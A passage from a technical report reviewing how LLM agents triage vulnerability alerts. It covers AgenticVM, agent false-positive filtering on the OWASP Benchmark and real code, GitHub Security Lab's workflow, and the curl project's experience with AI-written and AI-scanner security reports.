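A system can also shorten the list of alerts without deciding which ones apply. *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, May 2026) reports that its system, AgenticVM, reduced the number of alerts by up to 98%. The paper calls the system's six components agents, though several are ordinary rule-based programs. They read scanner reports, check the findings against databases and information about the project, predict missing severity scores, combine the results, rank them, and recommend fixes. The language model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, mainly reads unusual report formats and writes the recommendations.

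The 98% comes from Train Ticket, a demonstration application for which the scanners reported 3,983 findings. AgenticVM merged repeated reports of the same flaw into 155 CVE records, then set aside the 73 with a severity score below 7.0, leaving 82. Merging duplicates therefore accounts for 98% of the reduction, and a fixed severity threshold for the rest. Neither step checks whether the vulnerable code can run.

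Arifin and colleagues write that the system reduces analysts' work "without compromising risk visibility", but their results do not support this. The ranking does not use evidence of exploitation, so a flaw that attackers are already using would drop out if its score were 6.9. On a second application, Online Boutique, the system's decisions matched the reference decisions only 29.7% of the time. Arifin and colleagues caution that this figure is mainly useful for comparing versions of the system. Their data for Online Boutique are also inconsistent, with 118 findings and 17 priority items in one table but 32 and 6 in another.

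The severity predictor did better, averaging 89.3% accuracy across the eight CVSS metrics. However, the three real applications never needed it, because every CVE record already had a score. Only two records in an artificial test lacked one.

### Fixed steps or a free agent

The current version of NVIDIA's agent runs its basic checks in a fixed order and leaves only the harder questions to a model. Meulien (2026) tried to measure the benefit of fixing the order. The study, *Design and Evaluation of a Context-Aware Orchestration Framework for Vulnerability Prioritization*, is a master's thesis written at Delft University of Technology with the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

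The thesis compares two systems that use the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same data. In the fixed workflow, a program retrieves the CVE record, the affected servers, their owners and their compliance records in a set order, and the model only writes the answer. In the free agent, the model decides which tools to call and when. On a test of 14 questions about five CVE records and six servers, the fixed workflow scored 98.4% and the free agent 90.0%. The gap was wider on questions that required finding all affected servers and their owners, where the fixed workflow scored 96.2% and the free agent 77.7%.

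These scores provide little evidence of how the two systems behave on their own, because both answered every question perfectly at first. Meulien then inserted errors at random, such as skipped steps and invented lines, and chose higher error rates for the free agent. He justifies the higher rates by arguing that a free agent has more opportunities to go wrong. That is plausible, but setting the rates this way assumes much of what the experiment was supposed to find out.

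Meulien also repeated the test with all error rates multiplied by 0.5 and by 1.5, using five random sequences of errors each time. The free agent still had higher rates than the fixed workflow at every setting. But comparing the fixed workflow at its highest setting with the free agent at its lowest gives roughly similar error rates:

| Inserted error | Fixed, standard | Free, standard | Fixed, × 1.5 | Free, × 0.5 |
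|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | 6% | 22% | 9% | 11% |
| Lost server | 10% | 18% | 15% | 9% |
| Wrong input to a tool | 4% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Invented line | 5% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Unnecessary tool call | 2% | 25% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Missing field | 8% | 14% | 12% | 7% |
| **Average score** | **94.7%** | **85.6%** | **93.5%** | **92.7%** |

With similar error rates, the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to less than one, so the thesis gives almost no evidence that a fixed order makes answers more accurate. A better reason to use one is that ordinary code does not skip steps it has been programmed to take. A fixed order also makes it easier to see which evidence the model received.

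### Different results from the same input

An agent can reach different conclusions about the same unchanged product on different days. ZeMicheal and colleagues tested the first stage of NVIDIA's system by generating 18 checklists for each of six vulnerabilities, and got between 6 and 14 distinct checklists per vulnerability.

Most of the differences were small. The researchers measured how much the checklists' text differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For four vulnerabilities, the two most different checklists were between 0.14 and 0.25 apart. For the other two vulnerabilities, the distance was about 0.45 because some runs added an extra item. Changing the examples in the model's instructions reduced one of these distances to 0.17 and the other only to 0.38. The researchers did not measure whether different checklists led to different verdicts. Omitting a question about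 configuration could reverse a verdict, though rewording a question may have no effect.

*VEX-Bench* does measure variation in the verdicts. Across three runs, the standard deviation of recall was 9.1 percentage points for GPT-5.5, or two of the 22 affected projects, and 13.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or three projects. A company that runs the agent once on each alert would not see this variation. It could run the agent several times and have a person check every alert on which the verdicts differ, but this would multiply the cost and would not catch errors that occur in every run. In five runs on Online Boutique, for example, AgenticVM selected nearly the same number of priority items each time, while its agreement with the reference decisions stayed at around 29%.

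## Agents that dismiss scanner alerts: a controlled comparison and GitHub's own use

An alert about a known flaw in a library comes with a CVE record that an agent can look up, but alerts about a team's own code usually have no such record. Static analysis tools produce these alerts by searching source code for signs of a weakness without running the program, and most of the alerts are false positives. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared agents that try to dismiss the false positives. On an artificial test, the best agent cut the false-positive rate from 98.3% to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 22% of the real vulnerabilities.

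### Why static analysis over-warns

Many static analysis tools trace values that an attacker could control, such as the contents of a web request, and raise an alert if one may reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command. Tracing every value exactly through millions of lines of code would take too long, so the tools approximate, and their makers usually prefer a false alert to a missed flaw.

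Xiong and Zhang give an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project publishes for testing such tools:

1. The program reads a value from a web request.
2. It puts two entries into a HashMap, which stores each value under a key. A fixed piece of text goes under key A, and the value from the request goes under key B.
3. It reads back the entry under key A.
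4. It uses that entry in a system command.

The command contains only the fixed text, so an attacker cannot influence it. Two widely used tools, GitHub's CodeQL and Semgrep, raise an alert anyway. They track that untrusted data went into the map and that something came out, but not which key it came from. A person reading the program would easily see which key was used.

In real projects, many false positives depend on facts outside the flagged lines. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) reviewed 500 CodeQL false positives from Java projects. In 36.6% of them, CodeQL had missed a check or some other constraint that makes the code safe. Another 29.4% were in code that attackers cannot normally reach, such as an offline evaluation tool in Apache Tika. In 27.6%, CodeQL had treated a trusted source as untrusted. In Apache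 Kylin, for example, a web request can influence where the program copies a file, but only an administrator may send that request.

### Three agents and three models

Xiong and Zhang tested three general-purpose coding agents. OpenHands works in a developer's workspace with an editor and a terminal, and SWE-agent searches and edits whole repositories. Aider answered in a single round in this study, so it behaved much like an ordinary prompt. Each agent ran with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat. The Claude and GPT versions date from May and August 2025, so newer models may do better. For comparison, each model also judged each alert from a single prompt containing the alert and the flagged file.

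Of the 2,740 programs in the OWASP Benchmark, 1,415 contain a vulnerability and 1,325 are safe, though many of the safe ones look dangerous. Four static analysis tools together flagged 1,303 of the safe programs, which gives the starting rate of 98.3%. (The paper's abstract has "over 92%", which appears to be the size of the best reduction in percentage points.) The table shows the false-positive rate that remained after each system had reviewed the alerts:

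| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 23.0% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| Aider | 14.3% | 20.3% | 13.2% |
| OpenHands | 14.9% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| SWE-agent | 6.3% | 14.1% | 13.1% |

To see where the agent's advantage came from, Xiong and Zhang examined 256 safe programs that Claude misjudged from a single prompt but judged correctly inside SWE-agent. In about half of them, the agent had opened a file other than the flagged one. One program seemed to use weak encryption because its code names a weak method as the fallback, but the agent opened the configuration file and found that it selects a stronger one. In another program, a database command would depend on a cookie only if (7 × 18) + 106 was not greater than 200. The agent calculated the result, 232, and concluded that the command did not depend on the cookie.

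DeepSeek did better without an agent. Inside SWE-agent, it reported vulnerabilities in 145 safe programs that it judged correctly from a single prompt. Many of its explanations concerned something other than the alert, such as error messages that reveal internal details. Xiong and Zhang call this scope drift, because the agent looks for any flaw instead of checking the alert. Some of these other flaws may be real, but reporting them counts as a mistake in the test.

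The agents cost little to run. SWE-agent with Claude used about 131,000 tokens per alert and cost $0.15, so reviewing all 1,303 flagged safe programs would cost about $196. OpenHands with Claude was the most expensive at $0.19 per alert, and Aider with DeepSeek was the cheapest at $0.003. Human review costs far more. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* that staff at the Chinese technology company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alert.

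The false-positive rates in the table cover only the safe programs, so a system that dismissed every alert would score a perfect 0%.

### The real vulnerabilities they dismissed

On the OWASP Benchmark, Xiong and Zhang measured wrongly dismissed vulnerabilities for only one combination, SWE-agent with Claude. It completed 1,411 of the 1,415 vulnerable programs and dismissed 314 of them. The counts below follow from the rates they published for each type of weakness:

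| Type of weakness | Real vulnerabilities dismissed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hashing (CWE-328) | 109 of 129 | 84.5% |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 98 of 127 | 77.2% |
| Trust boundary violation (CWE-501) | 64 of 83 | 77.1% |
| Cookie without the "Secure" setting (CWE-614) | 18 of 36 | 50.0% |
| Path traversal and weak randomness (CWE-22, CWE-330) | 18 of 350 | 5.1% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 3 of 126 | 2.4% |
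| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3 of 272 | 1.1% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1 of 246 | 0.4% |
| LDAP and XPath injection (CWE-90, CWE-643) | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The first four types account for 289 of the 314 errors. Across the other types, the agent dismissed 25 of 1,036 real vulnerabilities, or 2.4%.

An agent can trace an injection flaw from the attacker's input to the dangerous command. Weak hashing may leave no such path to trace, and the agent has to decide whether the algorithm is strong enough for its purpose. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may treat weak-hashing alerts as mere advice about good practice, or assume protections that do not exist.

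Models may also examine reassuring claims less carefully than alarming ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with notes from an analysis program, some of which they had made false. False notes that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing did little harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. Verifying each note in a separate call before the audit raised one model's accuracy by 12 points and another's by about half as much. This is only indirect evidence about triage, because the false assurances came from a tool, not from the agent's own reading of the code.

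The same trade-off appears in alerts from real projects. Xiong and Zhang ran CodeQL on 79 vulnerable versions of open-source Java projects and randomly sampled 50 of the 3,426 resulting alerts. They judged 31 false and 19 true. The next table converts their percentages into counts. The totals vary because some combinations have results for fewer than 50 alerts.

| Model | System | False alerts dismissed | True alerts dismissed |
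|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single prompt | 19 of 31 | 5 of 19 |
| | Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| | OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| | SWE-agent | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5 | Single prompt | 24 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| | Aider | 25 of 27 | 8 of 14 |
| | OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| | SWE-agent | 25 of 28 | 9 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Single prompt | 21 of 31 | 11 of 19 |
| | Aider | 17 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
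| | OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| | SWE-agent | 15 of 29 | 2 of 19 |

The abstract reports that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false positives in real Java code, but OpenHands with GPT-5, which achieved that figure, also dismissed two-thirds of the true alerts. Most teams would be much better off using OpenHands with Claude, which identified 68% of the false positives and wrongly dismissed only 2 of the 19 true alerts. DeepSeek, given a single prompt, dismissed 11 of the 19 true alerts, so its good score on the OWASP Benchmark may only reflect a tendency to dismiss alerts whether or not they are true.

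The sample had only 50 alerts, and Xiong, the first author, labelled 48 of them over about 20 hours, consulting other experts when unsure. The other two matched a known fix. An alert counted as true if it described the code accurately, which does not prove that an attacker could exploit it.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The answers to the OWASP Benchmark are public, so models could score higher by remembering them, as in Favia's test. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on using language models to find vulnerabilities, raises this concern about the benchmark and similar test sets.

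Xiong and Zhang checked in two ways for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark. They gave each of the three models only the name of a test program and asked whether it was vulnerable, and none did better than guessing. They also searched the logs of 15,636 runs for phrases such as "training data" or "memorized" and found no statement that a model had seen the benchmark before. Neither check rules out memorisation, because the benchmark repeats the same few tricks many times, and a model could recognise a trick without knowing the file's name or mentioning that it had seen the trick before.

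The benchmark also contains hints that real code rarely has. In one case that SWE-agent judged correctly, it opened a helper file and found that the function supplying the data was marked as a safe source.

Xiong and Zhang also ran a test on newer alerts, which Favia's evaluation lacked. They chose five C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software. Each had fixed a vulnerability between January and March 2026, 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ends. CodeQL raised 804 suitable alerts on the versions just before the fixes. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 50, agreed on 43, and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 22 alerts false and 28 true.

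SWE-agent with Claude recognised 21 of the 22 false alerts (95.5%), while Claude with a single prompt recognised 8 (36.4%). Each dismissed one of the 28 true alerts. The labels were new, so the model could not have memorised them, although much of the code in these long-running projects is probably older than its training cutoff.

Xiong and Zhang then removed parts of the agent. When it could not open other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, mostly because it answered "unknown". When it had to answer in one step, it recognised only 9 false alerts. The single prompt still recognised 8 even when it included every file the full agent had opened. The agent's advantage therefore came from searching step by step, not just from having more code.

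The 95.5% is weak evidence about how well the agent would judge more serious alerts. At least 12 of the 22 false alerts flagged a variable as unused, which is rarely a security risk, and an ordinary text search could settle most of them. The full agent searched for the variable's name and found where the program uses it, in one case 64 lines below its declaration. These 12 alerts account for essentially all of the difference between the full agent and the version that had to answer in one step.

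### How GitHub Security Lab uses its agent

GitHub Security Lab looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects and regularly runs CodeQL on a selection of them. GitHub's *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* describes how the lab sorts the resulting alerts, mostly with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is older than the models in the comparison above.

Many of the alerts concern GitHub Actions workflows, which are automated jobs that run when, for example, someone proposes a change to a project. An outsider who can insert code into a workflow may gain access to the project's secrets. Often the alert is false because only maintainers can start the workflow, or because someone has disabled it. The lab divides the investigation into small, fixed tasks:

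1. A program fetches the alerts from CodeQL.
2. The model records what starts the workflow, which permissions and secrets it has, and whether it is disabled.
3. It finds the place where outside input enters and checks whether anything makes that input safe.
4. It looks for other workflows that call this one, because an attacker might reach it through them.
5. It writes a report from its notes, and a separate task checks the report for missing or contradictory information.
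6. A person reads the report and decides.

The model starts each task afresh so that earlier material does not distract it, and it saves its notes in a database for later tasks. It can only fetch and search files, not run the program. It must cite a file name and line number for what it records, which the reviewer can check quickly.

The model sometimes listed only some of the triggers for a workflow, or gave contradictory answers about whether the workflow had special privileges. These checks needed no judgement, so the lab moved them to ordinary code, which gave more consistent results. NVIDIA's researchers did much the same when their models struggled to compare version numbers. The lab also saves reviewers' reasons for dismissing alerts, and the model consults them when it assesses a similar alert.

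GitHub reports that this work found about 30 real vulnerabilities, many of them already fixed. It does not say how many alerts the agent processed, how many it passed to a person, or how many of the alerts it rejected were real vulnerabilities, so readers cannot calculate the agent's precision or recall.

The lab's researchers check every report before sending it, which protects other projects from false reports but does much less to catch real vulnerabilities among the alerts the agent rejects. The system discards incomplete or inconsistent reports, even though GitHub notes that a failed step can cause these problems. A real vulnerability could therefore be missed because a lookup failed. This is a reasonable choice for a lab that looks for flaws in other people's software, since any flaw it finds is useful, but a company securing its own product needs to know what the system misses.

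A company could measure this by having someone review a random sample of the rejected alerts. If a sample of 300 contained no real vulnerabilities, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all rejected alerts were real. The lab's system already allows this for some JavaScript alerts, because it files the ones it considers false under the label "FP" instead of deleting them.

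GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* gives fuller numbers for a related use, in which the model suggests possible flaws and then checks them. Across more than 40 repositories, the model suggested 1,003 flaws and classified 139 as real, which left 91 after GitHub removed duplicates. People rejected 20 of the 91 as false and 52 as too minor, and kept 19. About four in five of the 91 were real, but only about one in five was worth reporting. GitHub does not describe any check of the 864 suggestions that the model rejected.

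Maintainers have confirmed many of the lab's finds by fixing the code, which is strong evidence that an agent can pick out true alerts in software that people use. Unlike the lab's account, the OWASP Benchmark has a known answer for every program, so researchers can count both the real vulnerabilities an agent dismisses and the false alerts it keeps. But nobody depends on those programs, so an agent's results on them matter only if real code poses similar problems.

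### QASecClaw and the step from a benchmark to real code

QASecClaw (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) also has good results on the OWASP Benchmark. It scans the programs with Semgrep, then has a language model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, review the flagged files in batches of 15. False positives fell from 560 to 64. The number of real vulnerabilities reported fell from 1,273 to 1,233, so recall dropped from 90.0% to 87.1%.

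When the model fails to give a usable answer, QASecClaw keeps every alert in the batch, which is the opposite of GitHub's rule. The model failed in about 10 to 15 of roughly 122 batches, mainly because of network problems. Keeping those alerts may have added a few false positives, but it meant that no real vulnerabilities were dismissed because of these failures.

The recall figures for each weakness imply that 33 of the 40 lost vulnerabilities were trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes untrusted data with data it trusts. (Ameen and colleagues put the number at 48, which seems to include 15 that Semgrep itself had missed.) SWE-agent with Claude also did badly on this type. But QASecClaw lost only one real case of weak cryptography, while SWE-agent dismissed 98, so not all language-model agents fail on such alerts. QASecClaw's instructions name the weakness to look for, which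 may have helped its model treat a weak algorithm as a flaw in itself.

Semgrep raised 560 false positives in the QASecClaw test and about 990 in Xiong and Zhang's, on the same programs. The two studies may have used different rules or counted alerts differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable.

Ameen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic programs may not represent real systems. *RealVuln* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of real code, notes that the OWASP programs are so short and self-contained that a tool can do well without following data across files. Many of the false positives that Sajadi and colleagues found in real projects depended on who may use a feature or whether attackers can reach it. Small test programs contain little of that context.

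CodeQL flagged 97% of the vulnerable OWASP programs, but it found only 7 of 81 known vulnerabilities of the relevant types in the real Java projects that Sajadi and colleagues studied. They examined only the ten rules with the most false positives, so this result doesn't measure CodeQL as a whole. Still, an agent that only filters alerts cannot recover vulnerabilities the scanner missed.

Real projects also have a different mix of alerts. In *Memoir*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted 865 CodeQL alerts on real Java projects, of which 95.66% were false. In the OWASP Benchmark, slightly under half of the programs are safe. If SWE-agent with Claude made errors at the same rates on both, about 93% of the alerts it kept would be real on the benchmark, but only about 36% on the real projects. The same base-rate effect lowered the precision of the hypothetical filter at the beginning of this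 report.

Such a mix can also make a filter look better than it is. Guan and colleagues report that their system identifies false positives with an F1 score of 98.82%, but a program that dismissed every alert would score about 97.8%. Only about half a dozen of the roughly 130 alerts in their test set were likely to be real, and the published precision implies that the system dismissed roughly three of those.

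How many alerts count as real depends partly on the definition, so a filter may perform well under one definition and poorly under another. Of the 50 Java alerts that Xiong and Zhang labelled, 38% described the code accurately. Only 2, or 4%, matched the vulnerability for which the project was in the collection, which is close to the share in the Memoir data.

Results from company code suggest that the large reductions in false alerts carry over, along with the loss of real bugs. Du and colleagues tested several methods on 433 alerts from Tencent's advertising software, of which 328 were false and 105 were real. The best method combined a language model with conventional analysis of which paths through the code are possible. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alerts but also dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. With DeepSeek-R1, it dismissed 14% of them, yet Du and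 colleagues suggest that this version could replace a round of human review "without compromising reliability". The bugs were ordinary programming errors, such as dividing by zero, and not all of them would be security problems.

One way to reduce such losses is to check the model's reasons as well as its verdict. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to state which facts about the program its conclusion depends on, such as that a particular function received a particular object. Conventional analysis then checks those facts, and the system discards the explanation if they do not hold. If an alert has no supported explanation, the system labels it "uncertain". On 187 labelled alerts, the system rejected 89 of 97 false ones and kept 85 of 90 real ones.

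Chen and colleagues then ran it on 45,440 alerts from the 200 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub. For alerts it classified as real, the system tried to build an input that triggers the fault, and it reproduced 104 defects this way. Maintainers had answered reports on 26 and confirmed 24. AXE, another system, also looks for such evidence by testing running programs. But reproduction can only confirm alerts that the system has kept. Nobody has labelled all 45,440 alerts, so the number of real defects among the rejected ones is unknown.

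## curl: how machine-written security reports changed at one project

The studies so far mostly tested agents against answers that researchers had prepared. At curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, the maintainers who receive the reports judge them. In 2025, as AI-written reports became common, only about one report in 20 or 30 described a real vulnerability. By April 2026, the share had recovered to about 16%, but twice as many reports were arriving, and checking them took most of the lead developer's time.

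Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handled security reports in autumn 2025. A team of seven maintainers received three or four reports a week and sent a first answer within an hour on average. Deciding whether a report was right took hours or days and usually involved several maintainers. The project is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so the team also decides which flaws in curl get a CVE number. It rates the severity of each of these flaws as low, medium, high or critical and does not use CVSS scores.

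### A false report from 2025

In May 2025, someone used HackerOne, a website for reporting vulnerabilities, to tell the team about a "novel exploit" in curl 8.13.0. The alleged flaw concerned HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol for fetching web pages. An HTTP/3 connection can carry several transfers, called streams, at once. The reporter claimed that an attacker could exploit streams that depend on each other in a circle.

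The report described a test setup and included a demonstration of the attack and output from GDB, a program developers use to inspect crashes. But the function that supposedly contained the flaw does not exist in curl, and the GDB output was fake, as Brockmeier (2026) explains in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides that appear to describe the same report, Stenberg (2026) adds that the crash does not happen either.

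Searching the source code for the function's name would have exposed the report within a minute. But GDB output normally means the reporter has seen the program crash, so a maintainer who trusts it will start looking for the cause. Stenberg told his audience that he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and wasted far too long on this one.

Stenberg suspected that people sent machine-written reports for the money. The project's bug bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and reporters tended to label everything critical. The team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them did little good, because they could open a new account the next day. Stenberg estimated that one report in six used to be real.

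Other people were already using AI to find real flaws in curl. According to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, AI-powered tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities the project was waiting to publish. During that week and the next two, the team received 27 reports through HackerOne and confirmed two. Some good reports also came by email, as he noted in the 20 December issue. The longest report in the third week was 736 lines, as he recalled in the 27 December issue.

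### The end of the bounty

The week of 12 January 2026 began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. By 16 January, according to that day's *Daniel's week*, the project had received 20 reports in 2026, a weekly rate more than twice that of the previous autumn. Stenberg was already preparing to end the bounty to remove the incentive for poorly researched reports. He hoped people would still report real vulnerabilities without payment.

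On 1 February, the project ended the bounty and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived, but some were still junk. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 that it was too early to know why the number had fallen.

GitHub did not suit curl's handling of security reports, and Stenberg (2026) lists 15 complaints about it in *curl security moves again*. GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports, which risked leaking them. The maintainers could not publish false reports, label them for later statistics, or discuss a report without the reporter seeing their comments. On 1 March they went back to HackerOne and still offered no bounty.

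### More reports and better ones

The fabricated reports did not come back. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Many more of the others described real bugs. Almost every reporter used AI to some degree, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

The higher confirmed rate did not reduce the team's work. If the three or four reports a week in September 2025 were typical of that year, the team confirmed about one vulnerability every seven weeks, at a rate of 4%. At seven reports a week and a rate of 15.5%, it confirms about one a week. The number of reports that were not vulnerabilities also rose, from roughly three a week to six.

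By late May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost all his working time on them and says his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The 24 June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl release until then, according to *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl, Including Oldest Issue Ever* (AISLE, 2026). AISLE is a security company whose AI system found six of the 18.

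The maintainers then refused vulnerability reports for all of July. CNA rules require an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours, but Stenberg judged the risk small, and no emergency arose. Several other projects took similar breaks. He had expected a backlog of reports in August, but three weeks after the pause ended, he described the rate as "rather low" in *Daniel's week* of 23 August 2026.

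The numbers rose again in September. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that the team rated high, only the third with that rating since 2021. After a certain kind of failed upload, curl kept using memory it had already freed. In theory, a malicious server could use this to run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg considers this extremely difficult in practice and a crash much more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

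A week before curl 8.23.0 was released, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that it would fix 22 flaws. Two days later the count had reached 24, a new record and the number given in the release notes of 14 October, *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026). Soon afterwards, about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

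The project now asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, gives overload as the only reason for the change. He hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws before users get a fixed version.

By mid-November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, Stenberg wrote in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. In April he had expected to publish about 50 over the whole year. The 81 include flaws that the project had not yet published. In *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, he reported that 19 were waiting for the next release.

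| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI-written reports | – | About 1 in 6 |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week in September | 1 in 20 or 30 by the end of the bounty |
| 1–16 January 2026 | 20 | None in one batch of 7 |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Late May 2026 | More than 1 a day | – |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day at the peak | – |
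| Week to 21 November 2026 | 8 | None |

The last row comes from *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. If 15% of reports are confirmed, a batch of eight would contain no vulnerability about 27% of the time, so that week is not a sign that quality had fallen.

### What four AI-assisted reviews found

Companies have also scanned curl with AI systems and sent the team their findings in batches. These batches are easier to judge than the general inbox because each has a known source and number of findings.

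| Review | Findings sent | Confirmed vulnerabilities | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 bug, 3 false positives |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 when reported | Bugs, unclear documentation, a few false positives |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | – |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 bugs, 3 that were not bugs, 1 that was backwards |

Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at the time. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already describes. The results also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Mythos was therefore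 much more reliable at finding bugs than at identifying which ones threatened security.

An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the June review. According to *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, the review was part of a cooperation with OpenAI, and Stenberg presumes that the engineer used OpenAI's models. The 22 findings varied in severity, and Stenberg does not say how many Trail of Bits considered vulnerabilities, so the rate of one in 22 cannot be compared with the other rates.

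The 45 findings came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects that sign up. curl joined in late October because Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic rated one finding medium severity and the rest low. The curl team confirmed five (11.1%), all as low. The fix suggested in one finding would have replaced correct code with code containing the flaw that the finding described.

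Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem, either a vulnerability or a bug, which is an unusually high share. About 43% of the other 2026 reports were bugs, and vulnerabilities would bring that total to a little under 60% if the April confirmed rate still held. Five of the 45 findings (11%) were confirmed as vulnerabilities. That rate is below the year's average, but such a small sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 23%. The team had also just raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which would lower the rate even if the findings were as good as before.

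A scanner can be useful even when few of its findings are confirmed, as OSS Scanner was when it found the worst flaw in curl in three years. But a low confirmed rate means that someone has to read everything the scanner produces. On 5 December, the team had just received 25 more findings from OSS Scanner, all rated low, and put them aside until after the next release.

The reviews also show that an empty result is weak evidence that code has no vulnerabilities. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list of findings. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, AISLE then scanned the code and sent 29 reports, which led to six CVEs. Fort writes for AISLE, which has an interest in the comparison, but Stenberg's posts are public and the release of 2 September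 includes the fixes. The October release fixed 24 more vulnerabilities. Few of them are likely to have been introduced after the empty scans, so the tools probably missed most of them.

### When a true bug is not a vulnerability

A bug counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to do harm. Two bugs the team fixed in June illustrate the difference. Both involved a web address ending in a dot, which is allowed but rare.

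- Websites can store small pieces of data, called cookies, in a program such as curl. A site under `co.uk` must not set a cookie for `co.uk` as a whole, because curl would then send it to every other site with that ending. curl checks for this, but the check failed when the name ended in a dot. A malicious site could therefore set a cookie that curl would send to unrelated sites. The team counted this as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-8924.
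- With two dots at the end, curl confused its own record of which sites require an encrypted connection. But a name with two final dots is invalid, and the internet's address system rejects it. It can work only if someone has set it up by other means, such as an entry in their own computer's list of names. The team now rejects such names, and Stenberg does not describe this problem as a vulnerability.

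To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to understand the code and know who controls the input, what the documentation promises, and whether anyone would use curl in that way. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that AI systems are still bad at making this distinction and at judging severity, but so are human reporters. He also sees more reports that depend on bizarre combinations of curl's options. The reported behaviour is real, but either no application is likely to use that combination, or the failure would be so obvious that developers would notice it at once.

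Even maintainers find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided it was "just a bug", as he wrote in *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026. A benchmark that treated the team's first answer as correct would have marked an agent wrong for calling it a bug, which became the final answer.

The label matters because a vulnerability creates much more work than a bug, and that work protects nobody if no realistic user is at risk. The team can fix a bug in public and do nothing more. A vulnerability also needs a CVE record and an advisory that explains the flaw and lists the affected versions. The project copies the fix into three older versions that it maintains for customers. Everyone who ships curl inside a product then has to check whether the flaw applies to them, which NVIDIA's agent tries to determine.

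Yet the team cannot avoid it by refusing to give minor flaws a CVE number, because the reporter can appeal and get one from another organisation. Stenberg has responded by applying a stricter definition of a vulnerability, rejecting more reports on the ground that the problem does not hurt any real user or application.

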